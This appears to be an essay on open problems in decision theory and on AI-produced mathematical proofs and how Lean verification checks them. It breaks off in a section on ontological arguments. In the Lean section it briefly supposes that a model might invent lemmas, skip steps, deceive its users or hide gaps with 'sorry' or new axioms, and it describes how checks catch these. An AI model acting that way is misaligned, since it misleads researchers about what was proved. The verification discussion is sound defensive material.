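# Can Language Models Make Progress on Open Conceptual Problems in Decision Theory?

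## Open conceptual problems in decision theory and what progress on them looks like

Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and aims. Its standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This advice is enough for most choices, but it is unclear how to apply it when a choice is also evidence about something the chooser cannot affect, as when somebody has already predicted the choice or a copy of the chooser faces the same one. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which probabilities to use in these cases, and proposed solutions have raised further problems.

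Those problems are an awkward test for language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Experts disagree about what a right answer would be, whereas a mathematician can check a model's proof and a laboratory can test its prediction. It therefore takes some care to say what a model would have to produce for it to count as progress.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the person and forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The person knows all of this,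 and knows that the predictor is right with probability p for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

Nozick restated the two main arguments in 1974, as a guest in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. One of them weighs each outcome by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if the predictor errs and $1,000 if the predictor is right, so it is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, or $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. At p = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it.

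The other argument starts from the fact that the prediction has already been made. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing the person does now can change that. Let q be the probability that it is there. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever the values of q and p. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory (CDT), which says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), credits the theory to work that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, and traces the dispute to two kinds of "if". One-boxers rely on "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire," while two-boxers, including Lewis, rely on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand," and both sentences can be true at once.

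Nozick favored two-boxing and supported it with a parallel case. A person does not know whether their father is S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people toward scholarship. The person would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, with or without the disease. Yet choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is the father, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probability given the choice will play baseball. Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild" because the choice changes the person's estimate of who their father is but not who their father is. He acknowledged that whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently, so a parallel alone does not settle the difficult case.

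One-boxers end up with millions and two-boxers with thousands, so one-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question that gave Lewis his title: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a million to choose, because the predictor set the riches aside for people who would choose irrationally. But a one-boxer can consistently deny this account, and Lewis concludes that the exchange is a standoff. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate and still no consensus.

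### Choosing for a copy

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that Newcomb's problem does not require a fantastic predictor, which would make the problem matter more. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. If both leave it ("cooperate"), both get a million. If both take it ("defect"), both get a thousand. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the other player is a copy of you. The copy's choice then plays the role of the prediction, since your million depends on a process that tends to match your choice and that you cannot influence. An EDT agent cooperates and a CDT agent defects. The copy need not be a good one, because with these payoffs an EDT agent cooperates whenever the probability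 of a match is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists call a problem Newcomb-like when your decision is evidence about what a predictor, copy or similar agent has done.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory that agrees with EDT about the boxes and with CDT about the inherited disease. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The paper compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, because both compute the same sum. Similarly, a copy of the agent computes the same decision as the agent, and so does the model inside an accurate predictor, but a gene does not. The FDT agent therefore cooperates with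 a copy and takes one box, but ignores the gene and goes to graduate school. (The paper uses a variant in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and the FDT agent smokes.) FDT develops a possibility Nozick had left open, that the hard case differs from the clear one in a way that matters.

Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed and a the act under consideration. EDT maximizes the ordinary conditional expectation E(V | x, a). CDT maximizes E(V | x, do(a)), where the "do" operator sets the act by outside intervention and updates only what is causally downstream of it. FDT maximizes E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)), where the intervention sets the output of the decision procedure and updates everything that depends on that output.

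The theories also disagree when the agent can see the money. Suppose that both boxes are transparent and that the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both full. If both are full, CDT and EDT agents take both. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, since agents who would take it almost always find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In that case, a driver who is good at detecting lies rescues a dying traveler only if the traveler will really pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that shift with the story. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that someone facing two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both, and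 that an act is not justified by the fact that people disposed to it fare better. The dispute is over whether "rational" describes the best act in the situation one is in or the way of deciding that has the best results overall.

### Deciding without updating

Wei Dai had reached similar verdicts eight years earlier by a different route. His 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X and compares what would follow from returning different outputs. Every program that calls S, or runs something logically equivalent to it, would receive the same output. The agent regards the world as a large program that contains such calls, and chooses the output that leads to the best run of the whole program. A copy of the agent counts as another of these calls, and a good predictor approximately does too.

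Unusually, the agent never discards possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay. If the prediction is perfect, an agent who starts with $100 and would pay has an average balance of $5,050 over the two outcomes, compared with $100 for an agent who would refuse. Being a payer still gives the higher average with a poor predictor, so long as it raises the chance of the prize on tails by more than one percentage point. CDT and EDT agents refuse once they have seen heads, although, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision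 Theory* notes, they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

Dai's proposal, which came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT), tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. The 2009 version chose an output for each input separately, which can leave copies of the agent that receive different inputs unable to coordinate. Dai corrected this in 2010. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) gives the corrected procedure. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all possible histories E, where U(E) is the value of E and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It chooses the mapping with the highest sum and, when an input arrives, gives the output that mapping assigns to it.

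| | Newcomb's problem, p = 0.99 | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Two full transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | both boxes | refuse |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | both boxes | refuse |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | one box | pay |
| UDT | one box | cooperate | one box | pay |

### What makes a question conceptual

A reader may accept every calculation so far and still not know which row of the table to follow. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of question conceptual. A conceptual question has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer is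 not. Nor is whether a fast algorithm for factoring numbers exists, however hard that may be to find out.

Many subjects mix questions of proof with questions of argument. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where people can prove whether a set of axioms is inconsistent but have to argue about which properties a voting rule should have. The open problems in decision theory also mix the two, in different proportions.

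Dai lists open problems in a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where he describes FDT as a variant of UDT and doubts that either is the clear advance its supporters took it for. He writes that the field once had one major open problem and now has many, most of them wide open. Three have drawn particular attention: how to define logical counterfactuals, how far an agent should be updateless, and how agents that can commit early should deal with each other.

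The list also includes a puzzle about a few CDT agents hidden among many UDT agents. If random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better, and it is unclear what follows from that. Other problems on the list concern humans, who care about themselves in particular, whereas UDT assumes an agent without such self-centered values. Humans also cannot read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about the correlation between their choices and other people's. Another open question is whether rival ways of reasoning about one's own place in the world are really different preferences, as UDT implies, and where those preferences would come from.

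### Logical counterfactuals

A CDT agent has a clear method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. It describes the world as a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from its causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that to find out what would happen if a person did not smoke, one deletes the equation for smoking, sets smoking to "does not smoke" in all the others, and recomputes. The person's lesion stays the same because it is a cause of smoking, not an effect of it, while the risk of cancer may change.

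FDT and UDT rely on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a deterministic procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give. For example, what would a deterministic program that takes one box have received if it had taken two? The program's output follows from its code as strictly as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048, so the question supposes a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so "If the program took two boxes, it would get $1,000" is true, and so is "If the program took two boxes, it would get a billion dollars." The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons its way to taking a $5 note over a $10 one, arises from this difficulty. There is no generally accepted account of when logical counterfactuals are true, and logicians are still proposing systems for the wider class of conditionals with impossible antecedents,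 as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the gap by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on its procedure's output. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical," because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison supports them only in part, because the mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent that has worked out its own decision knows that the alternative is false.

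Once someone proposes a definition, we can use mathematics to check whether it is consistent, whether it always gives a verdict, and how well agents that use it do in a specified set of problems. Deciding whether the definition picks out the things that a decision really bears on takes more than mathematics. For example, two calculators of different design compute the same sum, but it is less clear whether two people with similar upbringings compute the same decision. FDT's recommendations depend on the answer. A formal definition will supply one, but someone still has to judge whether it is right. Dai likewise asks both how to define these conditionals and whether the definitions lead to "reasonable decisions."

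### How far to be updateless

Given a set of policies and prior probabilities, we can calculate which policy is best. Decision theorists agree on that calculation for counterfactual mugging, but disagree about whether an agent who has seen heads still has reason to care what would have happened on tails. A defender of paying can point out that agents who would refuse will wish, before the coin is tossed, that they could bind themselves to pay. A critic can answer that it is now too late to bind oneself, and that paying $100 now gains nothing. The case for paying also depends on the agent's values. It is easy to make if the agent cares equally about how things go in every branch, and much harder if the agent cares mainly about itself in the branch it is in.

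*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating updateless behavior as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory proper, while keeping all the recommendations the same. This description may make paying more palatable, but people who accept it might agree about every act and still disagree about whether refusing to pay is irrational.

The mathematics becomes harder when the coin is logical, such as when the predictor uses the parity of a distant digit of pi. An agent that has computed the digit would have to choose as though it had not, and ordinary probability theory does not describe ignorance about arithmetic. Dai's 2009 post assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities. A theory of logical uncertainty would supply them instead, but it would leave open how much mathematics the agent should pretend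 not to know, since an agent that ignores too much can no longer work out which policy is best. Dai reports that it is unclear whether even the most obvious way to be updateless about logical facts works.

### Early commitment and bargaining

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can dare or swerve. If I visibly commit to daring before you decide, your best response is to swerve, so I can benefit from committing early. You have the same reason to commit first, and if we both commit to daring, we crash. Agents that reason about each other's programs face this race even without communicating, because the advantage goes to whichever settles on a policy after thinking less about the other. An updateless agent seems especially vulnerable to this problem because it aims to follow policies chosen before it learned anything.

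Binding agreements do not remove the problem. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider players who can make any joint commitment but cannot agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. In Chicken, if each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, both see a fair lottery between the two outcomes as a loss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a safe Pareto improvement, which is a commitment to play a new game with the same strategic structure, in which every outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. No rational player would concede unprompted, but the players can agree to use that option and share the payoff.

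| Outcome | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. For example, when the new game ends in "first dares, second swerves," they actually play "dare" and "concede," and the first player hands over 3 of the 8. Each player gains or breaks even, however they would have played the old game.

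Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove when such improvements exist. If players can also sell outsiders a contract that depends on the result, improvements exist in essentially every game that is not constant-sum. The theorems assume that players never choose an act when an alternative is better whatever the other player does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Utility theory gives some support to the second assumption, since rescaling payoffs doesn't change preferences, but it is debatable whether a real agent would carry its expectations over from one game to the other. It is also debatable how to choose among several improvements, which may favor different players. Cooper and colleagues include what makes an equilibrium "good" or "fair" among their examples of conceptual questions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that an agent must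 reveal its strategy or source code to make its commitment conditional on another's, which is a practical obstacle.

### Five kinds of contribution

These problems have mathematical and conceptual parts, so "progress" on them can mean quite different things. A person or a model might make any of five contributions, which differ in how well anyone can check them.

The most modest kind of progress is *finding a known result*. Lewis opened his 1979 paper by noting that several authors had already seen a relation between the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Pointing a researcher to such work adds nothing to the field but may save the researcher months, and the researcher can confirm the result is there by looking at the source.

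*Proving or refuting a stated claim* does add something, as Lewis's 1981 paper shows. Lewis asked whether one-boxers and two-boxers must both accept that a predictor can reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect the million, which makes one-boxing rational by that standard. The same happens with two-boxing. If EDT ranks the acts equally, nobody gets the million, and two-boxing is then better by $1,000. Every case ends in contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. Anyone can check the argument. It did not settle whether to take one box or two, but it showed two-boxers that a reply they might have thought neutral, that the predictor rewards irrationality, was part of their own position.

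*Producing an objection* means finding a case or consideration that a position cannot easily accommodate. Nozick first used his story of the two possible fathers as an objection to a principle he had formulated himself. Under that principle, an agent may appeal to dominance (one act does better in every state of the world) only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can often agree on whether an objection succeeds even when they disagree about the conclusion, though this agreement is less secure than agreement about a proof.

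Dai's contribution in 2009 was *proposing a new formalism*. Readers could test parts of it by calculation, and the 2010 correction shows that a formalism can be wrong by its author's own standards. Calculation cannot establish whether Dai's formalism captures rational choice.

The most ambitious contribution is *giving good reason to change one's view of which theory is right*. Neal attempts this for CDT. He argues that a realistic predictor, accurate enough for EDT to favor one-boxing but far from perfect, would rely on ordinary statistical patterns, and that two-boxing would then be plainly sensible. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, choosers could not tell whether they were the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes into the box, so CDT itself would recommend one-boxing. If Neal is right, the cases that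 drew people away from CDT never counted against it. An evidential theorist can follow every step and still think that one-boxing is right with the realistic predictor too. There is no answer key to settle this disagreement, and counting converts would not settle it either, since people also change their minds for bad reasons.

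## How AI systems prove mathematical results and how the proofs are checked

Language models are now very good at proving or refuting stated claims. During 2026 they settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. The same ability should apply to the mathematical parts of decision theory's open problems. For many of the new results, few people, if any, have read the proof, but a computer program has checked every step. It therefore matters what such a check establishes.

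### How a model finds a proof

Current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Given an open problem, a model uses this text to try an approach, calculate examples, find where the approach fails and try another. If it reaches a complete argument, it writes it up in ordinary mathematical prose. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that one prompt to one AI agent was enough for most of the results OpenAI released in October. Other proofs needed a more elaborate setup. Scientific American describes a prompt that told a model to divide its work among up to 64 parallel agents, since agents that communicate are less prone to false proofs and made-up references. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort.

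People often help develop an AI system's ideas into a finished paper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in August, using about $2,000 of computation in total. Staff then worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In November, three researchers published a proof that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 4 Carbon found the outline and the main intuition with little human guidance, and that the result has a complete Lean proof.

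### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. The author first states the theorem in Lean's language. An earlier calculation showed that one-boxing has the higher expected value, by EDT's reckoning, whenever the predictor's accuracy p exceeds 0.5005. In Lean, with its standard mathematical library loaded, the claim and its proof look like this:

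```
theorem one_boxing_better (p : ℝ) (h : p > 1001/2000) :
    p * 1000000 > (1 - p) * 1001000 + p * 1000 := by
  linarith
```

The first two lines state that, for any real number p, given a proof h that p is greater than 0.5005, one-boxing is worth more than two-boxing. The last line calls `linarith`, one of Lean's "tactics", which are programs that search for proofs. `linarith` looks for a way to combine known inequalities, and here it only has to multiply h by 2,000,000 and rearrange.

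The tactic's output is one fully explicit expression. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and applying it to anything else is an error. The kernel, a few thousand lines of code, computes the type of each piece of the expression from a fixed set of rules. It accepts the proof only if every piece fits and the type of the whole expression matches the statement of the theorem.

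Research proofs work the same way on a much larger scale. A model writes the code, reads Lean's error messages and revises until the kernel accepts the result. The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. A model might invent a lemma, skip a hard step or try to deceive its users, but the kernel accepts only an expression of the right type, which is a proof. A bug in `linarith` does no harm either, because the kernel rejects any faulty expression the tactic builds.

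Some things still have to be trusted or checked separately. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that Lean code is an important signal but that AI-written code needs some tests first. One risk is that the code assumes what it should prove, either by using the keyword `sorry` to leave a gap or by declaring new axioms. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem relies on. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten August proofs contain no `sorry`. The kernel can also have errors. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false statement through. Running the same proof through an independently written checker protects well against this.

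It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A slightly wrong definition can turn a famous conjecture into an easy statement, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of that statement. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though not the proof. This can be quick. The formal statement of one October result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, is only nine lines long and uses the library's own definition of the function. The reading takes much longer when people dispute the definitions, as they do in decision theory.

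### Checking by calculation and by referees

Some results hardly need a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by applying polynomials to its coordinates. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches the space around each point. Where it is not zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* took for its title. Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable did work that led to the map. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

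- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and hence in all higher ones. Lean checks appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant.

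The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the example on his blog a day later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He writes that the map is very quick to check, but that brute force would have been unlikely to find it. Its polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once, far more than a searcher is free to choose.

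Human referees have checked other results. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Unlike a kernel, referees can judge whether a question is interesting and whether its definitions are the right ones. But refereeing requires experts, who are scarce. In February, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review." Small errors can also go unnoticed in a long argument. OpenAI retracted three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

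### The results of October and November

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result and give the following breakdown. (They count 372 problems, as does TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some reports gave 337.)

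| The October release | |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |

These figures imply that the model fully solved about 230 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. That is a very large number of open problems to solve at once, but a researcher who posed a single formal question about updateless agents probably would not get an answer. If the researcher had a hundred such questions, about as hard as those on OpenAI's list, they could reasonably expect a few answers, and the attempts would be cheap.

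On November 24, OpenAI released further papers, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture comes from linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. The constraints define a polyhedron, often in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way to solve these problems, moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The polyhedron's diameter is the number of edges needed to connect the two corners farthest apart. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter exceeded that bound by 5%. His result left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that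 some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter.

The 57-page paper proves that the diameters of some polyhedra grow faster than any polynomial, and the proof passed verification in Lean. Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Unlike the Jacobian example, this counterexample is far too large to check by calculation. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI system Huiberts used. She expects the result to have little practical effect, because working versions of the simplex method use tricks that the idealized picture of corners and edges omits.

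The November papers also contain a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture in combinatorics and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he ran two Polymath projects, open online collaborations among mathematicians, on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on sunflowers in 2015 and 2016. Neither project settled its problem, and OpenAI's model later resolved both. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the Hirsch disproof took or how far people steered the model.

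### New concepts or known tools

Some open problems in decision theory seem to need a new concept, such as an account of logical counterfactuals. It would therefore help to know whether the models solved mathematical problems by inventing concepts or by combining existing tools.

Recombination is easiest to see in a small result. *A very ample lattice polytope with a non-unimodal h∗-vector* (Hofscheier, Kurylenko and Nill, 2026) answers a question about polytopes whose corners have whole-number coordinates, using an example from the publicly available ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The example is the product of a known polytope with itself, and two other researchers had already constructed the class it belongs to.

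The Jacobian counterexample is more surprising, but in hindsight its ingredients are familiar too. Tao explains it by multiplying polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points go to one. But as long as the linear polynomial's root differs from both roots of the quadratic, a slight change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The construction must then be cut down to ordinary three-dimensional space, which works only for a particular kind of slice. Tao verifies this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric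 explanation.

The October result on the zeta function shows that known methods can also go much further than experts expected. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros have real part 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the paper includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving this much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

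Persistence seems to explain some of the successes. Most experts on the unit distance problem had tried to prove Erdős's conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematicians who checked the disproof were struck by the model's patience and focus. They thought even the few people looking for a counterexample would probably not have followed such a tedious path without some sign that it would work. Sutherland expects models to keep finding "easy" solutions to problems whose reputation for being hard discourages people from trying them.

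This is encouraging for the formal side of decision theory, where most of the possible combinations of tools have been tried by few people. It is weaker evidence about whether AI systems can invent concepts. When a mathematical proof introduces a new concept, mathematicians can test its usefulness independently by checking whether it helps prove something they had already stated. A definition of logical counterfactuals has no comparable test, because researchers also disagree about what the definition should achieve.

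### What people can learn from the proofs

The October papers are hard to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the writing was so bad that it is "impossible to read it without AI help," but added that there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens." *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026), written for philosophers, quotes her and the independent advisory group that OpenAI had set up with mathematicians. The group called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding" and asked for all the prompts and the models' full reasoning. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for ten results.

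An important theorem can go unnoticed in papers like these. On December 5, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported in *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика* that researchers had found a major result about Boolean circuits in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. The result is a lower bound on the resources needed by these circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. OpenAI had not listed it as a separate discovery.

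Mathematicians disagree about how much they gain from a correct proof they haven't understood. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know a theorem until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That standard is stricter than ordinary practice, since mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. But Friedman is right that believing a theorem is different from understanding why it is true, and funders are now paying for understanding. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*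 (2026).

Understanding a proof matters even more when its theorem is supposed to change someone's mind about a conceptual question. Lewis's short proof that no predictor can reward irrationality by EDT's standard was useful because readers could see which assumption produced the contradiction. If a model instead proved, in 200 unreadable pages, that five attractive principles of rational choice are inconsistent, decision theorists would learn that they had to give up at least one principle. But they would have little idea which one until somebody worked out how the proof used each of them.

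### Results in neighboring fields

The fields closest to decision theory are game theory, social choice, economic theory and logic. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 groups of results from the October release, including several on games and logic.

The results on games mostly concern how hard it is to compute things that theorists have already defined. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token around a network, and each move has a payoff. One player tries to maximize the long-run average payoff and the other tries to minimize it. In the stochastic version, some moves are random. The October papers give algorithms for these games whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Kalai reports that by late November there was a fully polynomial algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic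 games where both players see everything. Another October result concerns PPAD, a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

Game theorists agree on what an optimal strategy is in a zero-sum game, so a faster way to find one is clearly progress. But these algorithms do not help resolve game theorists' disagreement about which equilibrium rational players should reach in a game like Chicken.

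The result closest to individual choice is about prophet inequalities, which compare a gambler who must accept or reject each offer as it arrives with a prophet who sees all the offers in advance. The new theorem covers a gambler who has seen only one sample from each source of offers and may keep only certain combinations of offers. It is about how well the gambler can do with limited information, and it does not involve predictors or copies of the gambler.

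In logic, the model proved that the Partition Principle, a consequence of the axiom of choice in set theory, does not imply that axiom. It also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. A third result, about pure type systems, which are formal languages related to the one Lean uses, shows that if every expression in such a language can be simplified to a final form, then every way of simplifying an expression eventually ends. None of the logic headings concerns conditionals with impossible antecedents or probabilities for unproved statements, the topics that would be most relevant to logical counterfactuals and updatelessness.

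The selection concentrates on computer science and combinatorics and has no heading for social choice, economic theory or decision theory. It leaves out most of the release, so the other papers could include results in those three fields.

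## What theorem provers can and cannot settle in philosophical arguments

Philosophers were using computers to examine arguments well before language models could write proofs. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof, while a proof assistant such as Lean mainly checks a proof that somebody supplies. Either can establish that a conclusion follows from some premises, or that the premises contradict each other. The best-known philosophical uses concern ontological arguments, which are attempts to prove that God exists by logic and definitions alone. These arguments have been disputed for more than nine centuries, and in two cases specialists using a computer found something they had missed.

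### Anselm's argument with one premise

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived. Such a thing must exist, he reasoned, since otherwise we could conceive of something greater. In 1991, the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta expressed the argument in formal logic with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
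- If the conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

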